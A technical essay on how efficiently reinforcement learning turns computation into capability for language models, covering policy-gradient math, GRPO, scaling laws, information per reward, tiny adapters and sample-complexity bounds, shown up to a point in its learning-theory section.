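# How Well Reinforcement Learning Uses Computation

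## What it means for a training method to use computation well

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and changing the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and robots, and AI companies now also use it to teach language models to solve mathematical problems, write programs and carry out long tasks. The main alternatives, supervised and self-supervised learning, use existing data. Supervised learning uses examples that come with the right answer, while self-supervised learning takes the answer from the raw data, as when a language model practises predicting the next word of a text. All these methods use computation, which researchers usually count in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part), but they differ in how much a model improves for a given amount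 of it.

The best-known argument for judging methods this way is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that leverage computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced hand-built knowledge of phonemes and edges. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that "seem to scale arbitrarily".

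The evidence does not clearly show that RL benefits from more computation as much as one might expect of a general method of learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published benchmark results that RL training typically needs 10,000 times more computation to achieve the gain that a model gets from using 100 times more computation when answering. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that RL still lacks the predictive rules that supervised and self-supervised learning have had for years.

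This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Sutton was comparing learning with hand-built knowledge, not ranking kinds of learning. His speech and vision examples succeeded mostly because of large datasets, and only the games involve learning from self-play. But he also wrote that he wanted agents that could discover things for themselves, which suggests RL, and he has since argued much more strongly for learning from experience. The essay leaves open how much computation that kind of discovery takes.

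### Three training loops

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in a huge body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of supervised learning for language models, uses the same process on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers.

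In RL, the model has no answer to copy, so it has to produce one. Suppose the task is a math problem with a known numerical result. The model, called the policy in RL, writes eight separate attempts. A checking program gives 1 to the two that reach the right number and 0 to the other six. The training program then compares each score with the group average of 0.25 and updates the parameters to make the two successful attempts more probable and the six failures less probable. The process then repeats with the updated model.

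The formula behind the update is short. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The quantity to raise is the expected reward J, the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x) · r(x, y). Nobody can list all possible answers. But the gradient of a probability (the direction in which a change of the parameters raises it fastest) equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself samples:

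∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

To compute the policy gradient, we sample some answers, find the parameter change that would make each one more likely, weight that change by the answer's reward, and take the average. The grader can be any program, since the formula uses only its score.

Raw rewards make the average very noisy, so practical methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it leaves the average unchanged and can reduce the noise considerably. According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, GRPO is the most common method in published work on large-scale RL for reasoning models. It uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73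 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, however much it contributed to the result. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the weights are zero and the group provides no training signal.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that one gradient formula covers pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and policy-gradient RL. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning take text from a fixed collection and give every token a weight of 1. Rejection fine-tuning, an intermediate method, samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones, so its weights are 1 and 0. Policy-gradient RL keeps sampling from the model as it changes and allows negative weights. RL and supervised learning are therefore more alike than their names suggest, and the differences that matter for computation are where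 the training text comes from and how much information the weights carry about it. Unlike pretraining data, RL data also change whenever the policy improves, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* gives this as a reason to doubt that the scaling laws of supervised learning carry over to RL.

### Where the computation goes

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass over one token takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about 4N, so pretraining uses about 6N FLOP per token. RL must first generate the token, which adds 2N, for a total of about 8N if the training program uses every generated token once and no other large network takes part. By this count, RL uses only a third more computation per token than pretraining, and generation accounts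 for a quarter of RL's total.

The breakdown is very different when measured by elapsed time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four RL algorithms on a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. Both papers propose ways to speed up generation, and their proposals look more useful in settings where generation is slow, but the explanation they give for the slowness is based on how the hardware works.

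When the text already exists, a graphics processor (GPU) can handle all its positions at once: it fetches the parameters from memory and applies them to thousands of tokens together. A model that is writing cannot do this, since the next token depends on the last. For one answer at a time it must fetch every parameter again for each token, and the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with a model of 70 billion parameters, which occupy 140 gigabytes, on an Nvidia A100 processor. The chip can perform 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generation needs one operation per byte. The chip thus runs at about 0.6% of its peak and produces some 14 tokens a second. (The sum is idealised, as one such chip could not hold the model.)

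Generating many answers in parallel helps, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them. With 64 answers, the ratio rises to 64 operations per byte, which is still below what the chip could do. The benefit shrinks during each round because answers differ greatly in length. As the short ones finish, the batch gets smaller, until everything else is waiting for a few very long answers, as *Beat the long tail* (2025) describes. In one step that *History Rhymes* monitored, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

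Engineers can recover some of this loss, for example by having a faster method draft several tokens for the large model to check in one pass, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is permanent. For now, a comparison in FLOP will make RL look more efficient than a comparison in GPU-hours will, so it matters which one a study reports.

### The pretraining scaling laws

Claims that RL scales badly usually carry an unspoken comparison with pretraining, where researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict the loss from the resources that go in. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding it back:

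- with the number of parameters N, as 1/N^0.076
- with the number of training tokens D, as 1/D^0.095
- with computation C, when spent in the best way, as 1/C^0.050

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the trend in computation held over eight orders of magnitude. That regularity made pretraining attractive to anyone with a large budget, since they could predict the result of a big run from a series of small ones. Pretraining is the standard of comparison, but it too has steeply diminishing returns. An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much.

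Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a budget. At 6N FLOP per token, training on D tokens costs

C ≈ 6ND

so a developer with a fixed C must trade a larger model against more text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27: most of any new computation should go into a bigger model.

That advice did not last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, of up to 16 billion parameters, and found by three methods of estimation that model size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of C. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each step, which developers lower gradually over a run. The 2020 study had used the same schedule for all its models, and this made short runs look worse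 than they needed to be. It had also relied on much smaller models. The fitted formula of 2022 was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where 1.69 estimates the irreducible unpredictability of the text, the second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data.

For DeepMind's model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives penalties of about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data. Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are about 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data. As expected from their lower total, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

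The constants are less reliable than the general rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the reported confidence intervals, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve where the law assumes a straight line. Even the best-studied case of scaling needed a substantial correction little more than two years after it was first published, so RL's newer laws may also need correction when they come under the same scrutiny.

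### Four questions in one

"RL scales badly" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often gets cited for another.

Sample efficiency is the improvement per example or, in RL, per episode (one complete attempt at a task). It matters most where attempts are slow or scarce, as with a physical robot. Compute efficiency is the improvement per FLOP. The two can differ even in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, but each token takes more computation to process. Ord's estimate concerns compute efficiency, and it compares RL with computation spent on answering, not with supervised training. The benefit of extra computation also depends on where it is used. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) notes that earlier RL studies that widened their networks often reported little benefit or even worse performance.

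A method's ceiling is the performance it approaches but never exceeds, however long it runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to RL runs and finds that different methods have different ceilings, so a method that does better with little computation can do worse with a lot. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* counts a method as scalable only if more data and computation let it solve harder problems with longer horizons, meaning more steps between the first action and the reward. Mastering many easy tasks is not enough to meet this criterion.

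The last criterion is predictability, which depends on how regular the curve is, so a method can be predictable even if its returns are poor. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found regular laws for a family of RL methods that learn to estimate future reward, though their mathematical form differs from that of supervised learning laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* argues that such laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. Wolfe considers RL laws informative but messier, and specific to each study. They also tend to predict the share of tasks solved, whereas pretraining laws predict loss, so the exponents of the two kinds of law cannot be compared directly.

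An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. The Light method trains a small network and can run 10,000 episodes on one unit of computation. The Heavy method trains a large network and can run only 1,000. Suppose that after C units, Light solves 60 × C/(C + 1) per cent of tasks and Heavy solves 90 × C/(C + 10) per cent.

| Units of computation | Light solves | Heavy solves |
|---|---|---|
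| 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 17 | 57% | 57% |
| 100 | 59% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 89% |

Light solves more tasks than Heavy on any computation budget below 17 units, and fewer on any budget above it. An experiment that stopped at 10 units would therefore make Light look like clearly the better use of computation. For the same number of episodes, Heavy always solves one and a half times as many tasks as Light, such as 45% against 30% after 10,000 episodes. Heavy also has the higher ceiling. But suppose that repeated runs of Light all land within a point of its curve, while one Heavy run in four collapses halfway for no evident reason. Light is then more predictable, and a laboratory with enough computation for only one run of 100 units has to weigh Heavy's better results against the risk of a collapse.

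## How much information a reward carries

Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token. In RL with a verifiable reward, which is computed by an automatic check, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and get back a single verdict of right or wrong. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) concludes that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining does.

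Information is measured in bits. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely events carry more information.

### The premises

The estimate rests on four figures:

- A token of training text carries at most about 16 bits early in pretraining, and about 3 bits for most of it.
- A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit per episode.
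- An episode on difficult tasks runs to between 10,000 and 1,000,000 tokens.
- A token costs about the same computation in RL as in pretraining.

The 16 bits come from the size of the vocabulary. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so identifying one token takes 15.6 or 16.6 bits, respectively. A model that has learned only how common each token is can still gain about 11 bits from each one. Once it can also use the preceding text, most tokens become easier to guess, and Ord estimates that the gain falls to about 3 bits per token.

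Ord checked that figure against GPT-4, which he took to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would store 3 bits per training token. The match is weaker than it looks, because 30 bits is roughly the memory a parameter occupies, and training cannot fill all of it with information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small model on random token sequences and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.4 bits per token. This correction is less than a factor of ten, which is small compared with the ratio Ord was estimating.

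Ord used public figures to estimate the length of an episode. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. For longer tasks, he used results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR let OpenAI's o3 model use around 16 million tokens per task, including input, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that such a task needs about a million tokens of output.

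If each token of text carries 3 bits and each episode's reward carries 1 bit, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as RL with 10,000-token episodes, and 3 million times as much as RL with million-token episodes. Generating the episodes adds a third to RL's FLOP, so the ratios per FLOP are closer to 40,000 and 4 million.

### Why the pass rate matters

Episode length is only half of the comparison. Information per unit of computation is a product,

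bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

and the bits per sample depend on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose that the answer is a single token and that the model produces the right one with probability p. A label, meaning the right answer itself, carries −log₂ p bits. A verdict on the model's own guess carries, on average, the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

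which is large only when the verdict could easily have gone either way.

| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 8% | 3.6 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.08 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row, where a label carries about 92,000 times as much information as a reward, even before accounting for differences in episode length. At a pass rate of 8%, the ratio is only 9. The bottom row matters for reliability. As Ord points out, a model that already passes nearly every time learns little from each further reward, yet many practical uses need pass rates above 99%.

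A label always carries at least as much information as a reward, because anyone who has the right answer can work out the reward for any guess. Rewards appear more informative above 50% in the table only because the label column gives the surprise of one particular answer, while the reward column averages over both possible rewards.

In real training runs, rewards often carry little information. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) used GRPO to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on simple Python exercises. Of all attempts, 83% earned nothing, and in 74% of the groups every attempt got the same score, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The average pass rate of 17% makes the rewards look much more informative than they were. If every exercise had that pass rate, all attempts would fail in less than half of the groups, even with only four attempts per group. Evidently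 the model could solve some exercises but hardly ever solved the others.

How bad this looks depends on the scale used to plot the chance of success. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, a reward carries a fair amount of information over most of the range. On a logarithmic axis, the climb from 1 in 100,000 to certainty has five equal stretches, each a tenfold rise, and a reward carries more than half a bit only within the last of them. The logarithmic axis shows how far an untrained model has to go, while a linear axis would fit the first four stretches into a tenth of its width.

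But it represents computation fairly only if every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount, and the pretraining laws do not imply that. Suppose the loss is −log p, where p is the pass rate, and it falls with computation at Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 then lowers the loss by a fifth and takes about 90 times the computation, while going from 1% to 10% halves the loss and takes a million times. On these assumptions, pretraining would use nearly all its computation on the last tenfold rises, where rewards are most informative. In RL, the early rises take the most computation, since a model needs about 1/p attempts to see its first success.

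A small self-published experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, trained a small network to memorise one number between 1 and N. When given the number itself, the network needed 2 episodes regardless of N. When told only whether each guess was right, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The write-up presents this as support for one bit per episode, but at that rate 7 episodes would be enough for N = 100, because log₂ 100 is 6.6. Binary entropy gives estimates much closer to the results. A guess with a 1% chance of being right yields 0.08 bits, so 6.6 bits should take about 82 episodes, and the same calculation gives 7 for N = 10 and 431 for N = 500.

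That evidence is weak, though. The write-up reports 60 runs, but nine conditions with ten runs each would make 90. An attempt to repeat the comparison on a language model failed, with only 3 of 120 runs converging.

### How small a change RL makes

If RL takes in little information, the change it makes to a model should take little space to store. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The thin matrices' shared inner dimension, called the rank, determines how many numbers LoRA trains.

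Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, claims that policy-gradient RL absorbs a roughly constant number of bits per episode, however long the episode and however large the model. The proof is short. One episode contributes to the update

G = A · ∇ log π(τ)

where τ is everything the model did in the episode and A, the advantage, is the reward minus the baseline. Given the current policy, the gradient on the right depends only on what the model happened to write. It would be the same under any reward function. Whatever the update reveals about the reward function must therefore come through the single number A, and if A can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. For pass or fail that is one bit. Thinking Machines restricts the claim to policy gradients, since a method that also learned to predict what its environment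 does next could take in much more from the same episode.

The accompanying experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest LoRA allows, has 3 million parameters for this model, more than enough to store that information. Training it reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept pace at first but fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity.

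In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained adapters far smaller than rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the main directions along which each weight matrix acts, then keeps these directions and a few random matrices fixed. Training adjusts only the coefficients that mix the random matrices, and many layers can share the same coefficients. In the main experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the set. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the known answer. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates with three random seeds and kept the best rate.

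RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL.

The ceiling of one bit per episode is also loose here. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, make 90,000 episodes and so allow at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits. Most of the gain on this test therefore fit into less than 1/400 of the information the ceiling allowed.

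The size of the gain is less certain. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the untrained model on GSM8K, taken from another study, and from that baseline the gain is only a few points. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters on difficult problems raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The supervised runs trained the model to imitate solutions it had not written, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

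Every test in that paper was mathematical. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, extend the finding to programming, general knowledge and database queries, where they compressed the gains of RL on a 4-billion-parameter model into a few kilobytes. They first ran RL with no limit on size, then trained a small adapter to imitate the result. Running RL directly on the small adapter lowered the performance they could guarantee by about 15% on average, so an adapter large enough to store what RL learns may still be too small for RL to train directly to the same level.

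The number of parameters is only a rough measure of how much information an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a model's feed-forward layers store 50% more than adapters of the same size on its attention layers. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that RL worked about equally well over a range of low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, so extra capacity can hurt performance.

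### Few bits, well aimed

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning to the relevance of the information each learns from. A worked solution contains the method, but also its own wording, order of steps and layout. Supervised learning cannot separate the method from the rest, so it uses capacity to fit all of it. In RL, attempts also vary in wording and layout, but the reward correlates only with the features that accompany success, and the effects of the others cancel out over many attempts.

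The same reasoning applies even more strongly to pretraining, where most of the text has no bearing on any particular task. Ord concedes this, giving the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the bits in pretraining text helps with mathematics. Then a token of text carries 0.0003 useful bits, and a token in a 10,000-token episode with a pass rate of 50% carries 0.0001, so the ratio falls from 30,000 to 3. Nobody has measured the true share, and it surely differs between tasks, so we cannot use the raw ratio to predict how much slower RL should be at learning any one of them. With million-token episodes, the useful share of text would have to be about one in 3 million for both methods to provide the same number of useful bits per token, which is harder to believe for a skill that people write about a lot.

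A reward applies to the episode as a whole, not specifically to the tokens that mattered, so the gradient is noisy. The reward must also measure the right thing. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies rewards learned from people's comparisons of answers, shows that a label can have high entropy while carrying almost no information about the quality it is meant to reflect. For example, a rater who picks between two answers by tossing a coin produces one bit of entropy per comparison but no information about which answer is better.

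Tan and colleagues directly compared how much information supervised fine-tuning and GRPO store. They trained the same adapter on a small Qwen model with each method, making three passes over 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with either method. They then compared the probability each trained model gave to its training answers with the probability it gave to similar answers outside the training set, and converted the gap to bits. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits of incidental detail specific to the training examples, over three times the roughly 57 bits stored by GRPO.

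In a second task they planted secret codes that the model could learn only by memorising them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none, although its rewards could have carried more than enough information to identify a code. GRPO made 1,536 attempts at a code that appeared 64 times in the training set, and at most 10 were right. The model started with roughly a 1-in-550 chance of producing the code, so by the binary entropy the rewards for those attempts could have carried nearly 30 bits, and identifying a two-digit code takes only 6.6. An ideal learner would have known the code after one success. GRPO reduced the uncertainty by about 0.2 bits, because at its ordinary settings a handful of successes raises an answer's probability only slightly.

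The ceiling on information is therefore a poor guide to how well RL learns. RL needed only a small fraction of what the ceiling allowed in the arithmetic problems, and it failed to use the information available in the secret codes. Ord's figures still hold as maximums, which is what he called them.

### Denser rewards

The one-bit limit applies only to pass/fail rewards. The simplest alternative is partial credit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates a limit of 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10, 16 bits for a 16-bit number, and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. The last figure assumes that each token is as unpredictable as a random draw from 150,000 possibilities, but readable feedback is more predictable than that. At 3 bits per token, the feedback would carry about 3,000 bits, and much of that would only reflect phrasing. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than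 a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score.

Written feedback may still help for another reason. According to a theoretical analysis in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), successes early in training can all push the model's internal representation in much the same few directions, and also training the model to predict the feedback adds some of the directions they miss.

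Developers can also give rewards during the episode. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to do it. A process reward model is a trained network that scores each step of the reasoning, so a ten-step solution gets ten scores instead of one. GRPO-VPS needs no extra network. At the end of each segment, it computes the probability of the known right answer and rewards the segment for the increase.

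A value function, a learned estimate of the reward to expect from a given situation, also provides a signal at every step. It learns from the same rewards, so it adds less new information than it may seem to. It lets the training program use what earlier episodes showed about which situations lead to success, without waiting for the current episode to finish. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) treats data efficiency more broadly, as a question of what information an agent should seek, how it should seek it and what it should retain. A developer can apply this idea without changing the reward, by choosing problems that the model passes about half the time.

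The best evidence that denser rewards help comes from Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used RL to teach models to produce one exact film quotation. A pass/fail reward taught nothing to models that almost never produced the quotation by chance. They also tried a reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the target. They conclude that RL can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before, if the reward is dense enough and correct. In a similar experiment on a single competition problem, a second language model gave credit for each of five intermediate results. Both of these denser rewards required detailed knowledge of the solution, which a developer with a hard new problem doesn't have.

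Partial credit can also slow learning. In the self-published memorisation experiment at N = 10, the network needed 7,004 episodes when rewarded for getting closer to the number, compared with 19 when given only the plain verdict. For larger N, it had not succeeded after 10,000 episodes with the partial-credit reward. The write-up attributes this to the network settling into near misses that earned partial credit. A denser reward seems to help only if the partial credit leads to the full solution. Clay and colleagues note that process reward models have a mixed record so far.

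### Starting from nothing and starting from a strong model

With this correction, the information argument can explain why RL is hopeless for teaching a network language from scratch but quick to improve a strong base model. How well RL works depends on how many bits the model still lacks and how many each reward supplies at the model's current pass rate.

In a hypothetical example, a base model has 1,000 ways of approaching a mathematics problem, one of which works on most problems. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits of information. If the model passes 8% of the time, each reward supplies up to 0.4 bits, so an ideal learner could find the right approach in about 25 attempts. Practical methods need far more attempts, but they still have little to learn. An untrained network that must produce a particular ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of success.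 Its rewards carry almost no information, and it would have to learn vocabulary, grammar and arithmetic, which take vastly more than 10 bits.

In Clay and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2-7B already produced the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts. With the pass/fail reward, it made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. With eight attempts per group, about one group in four contains a success at a pass rate of 3.5%, compared with one in 25 at 0.5%. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the pass rate made the difference. But Clay and colleagues also found that RL succeeded quickly when they first fine-tuned a given model on the quotation, and failed when they first fine-tuned it to avoid the quotation.

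Pretraining therefore raises the pass rate enough for rewards to carry information, and it reduces what RL has to learn to a choice among things the model can already do. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the second point. In four pairs of base and RL-trained models, the base model with an adapter less than 0.5% of its size matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on two mathematics tests.

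Ord hypothesises that, because rewards carry little information, RL will produce deep ability in the tasks that developers train on but fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere. RL made DeepMind's programs superhuman at Atari games and at Go, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose, so a better score on one test used to come with improvements nobody had planned. The model trained with GRPO mastered the task it was rewarded for but memorised none of the planted codes, which fits the hypothesis. Counting bits cannot confirm it, because breadth also depends on how many different tasks the developers include.

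## What learning theory proves about trial and error

The number of bits in a reward limits how fast any method can learn, but practical methods often learn far more slowly than that limit allows. Learning theorists instead count the episodes a method needs before its policy is close to the best possible. An upper bound is a number of episodes within which some algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. A lower bound means that, for every algorithm, some problem in a given class requires at least that many episodes. Lower bounds for RL can be enormous on problems that supervised learning handles easily, and upper bounds show which kinds of help reduce the number of episodes needed.

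### A lock with 20 choices

A learner might have to open a lock with 20 levers. In each episode it sets them one after another, each up or down. The reward is 1 if all 20 are correct and 0 otherwise, with no hint of which levers were wrong. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

| What the learner has | Episodes until the lock opens |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1,048,576 on average |
| One demonstration | 1 |
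| After each failure, the first wrong step | 21 at most, 11 on average |
| A base model that is right 90% of the time at each step | 8 on average |

Never repeating a guess would only halve the first figure. Knowing the first wrong step helps much more, because each lever has only two positions, so every failure reveals the correct position of one more lever. The base model opens the lock in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of episodes.

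RL faces three problems here that supervised learning does not. The first is exploration, because RL must find a good answer before it can learn from one. This search takes up nearly all of the million random episodes.

The learner must also work out which choices deserve the credit or the blame, a problem known as credit assignment. Before an episode, the chance that the base model will get its fifth lever wrong is 10%. After a failed episode, that chance rises only to 0.1/0.878, or 11.4%, so the learner has learned almost nothing about any one lever from the failure.

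The data also change with the policy. Suppose a few unlucky updates lower the model's chance of setting one lever correctly from 90% to 1%. Its success rate falls from 12% to 0.14%, and the average wait for a success rises from 8 episodes to 740. After the same drift, a supervised learner would still get the correct setting in its next example.

The 12% figure assumes that the model's errors are independent. A model that always sets the same 18 levers correctly and the same 2 wrongly is also right at 90% of the steps, but it never opens the lock.

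### Why rare success makes the gradient noisy

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse the policy gradient in its simplest form, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. On the lock only one sequence earns anything. Let p be the policy's probability of producing it, and let g be the gradient of log p. One episode then gives an estimate equal to g with probability p and zero otherwise, so

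mean = p · g, variance = p(1 − p) · |g|²

Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n. The size of the noise relative to the signal is therefore

√((1 − p) / (p · n))

Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal takes about 720 episodes with the base model and about 105 million with random guessing. If several different answers earn a reward, their gradients differ and the noise is at least this large.

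On the lock, supervised learning makes the same update g from every demonstration, while this form of RL makes it in only a fraction p of its episodes.

Subtracting a baseline does little to reduce the noise when success is rare. With a baseline of p, a success gets a weight of 1 − p and a failure gets −p, so if the gradients are of similar size, the few successes still produce nearly all the noise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the noise along with the signal. With groups of eight attempts, 35% of the base model's groups contain no success. For random guessing, only about one group in 131,000 contains a success.

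### Problems with finitely many states

The best-understood problems have a limited number of situations, called states, and the learner can recognise each one. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each, and H is the horizon. The goal is to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best.

The dependence on S, A and ε comes from the simpler problem of distinguishing an action that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts. With A actions to compare in each of S states, the total is about SA/ε². If the rules differ from step to step, the learner must learn them separately for each of the H steps, which adds a factor of H.

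The dependence on the horizon also varies with how each paper scales the reward. The table gives the best possible number of episodes for small ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Convention for rewards | Same rules at every step | Rules differ between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total per episode between 0 and 1 | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |
| Each step between 0 and 1 | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |

The lower row follows from the upper one. If every step can give a reward of 1, the total can reach H. An error of ε is then H times smaller relative to the total, so the number of episodes grows by a factor of H².

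Under the normalised convention in the upper row, a long horizon need not by itself make learning harder. A total reward that always lies between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however many steps contribute to it. Longer episodes also give the learner more transitions, which all help if the rules stay the same. RL with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 fits this convention.

The lock can still be hard, because the number of states can grow with the horizon. If the learner could see after each lever whether it had made a mistake yet, it would need only 39 states and would know its first wrong step. But if a state is the sequence of choices so far, there are about a million states. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

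### When good features are not enough

A learner with too many states to list in a table has to generalise between them. The usual theoretical model gives the learner d numerical features for each state and action, and assumes that a weighted sum of these features predicts something useful. In supervised learning, under this assumption, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with d.

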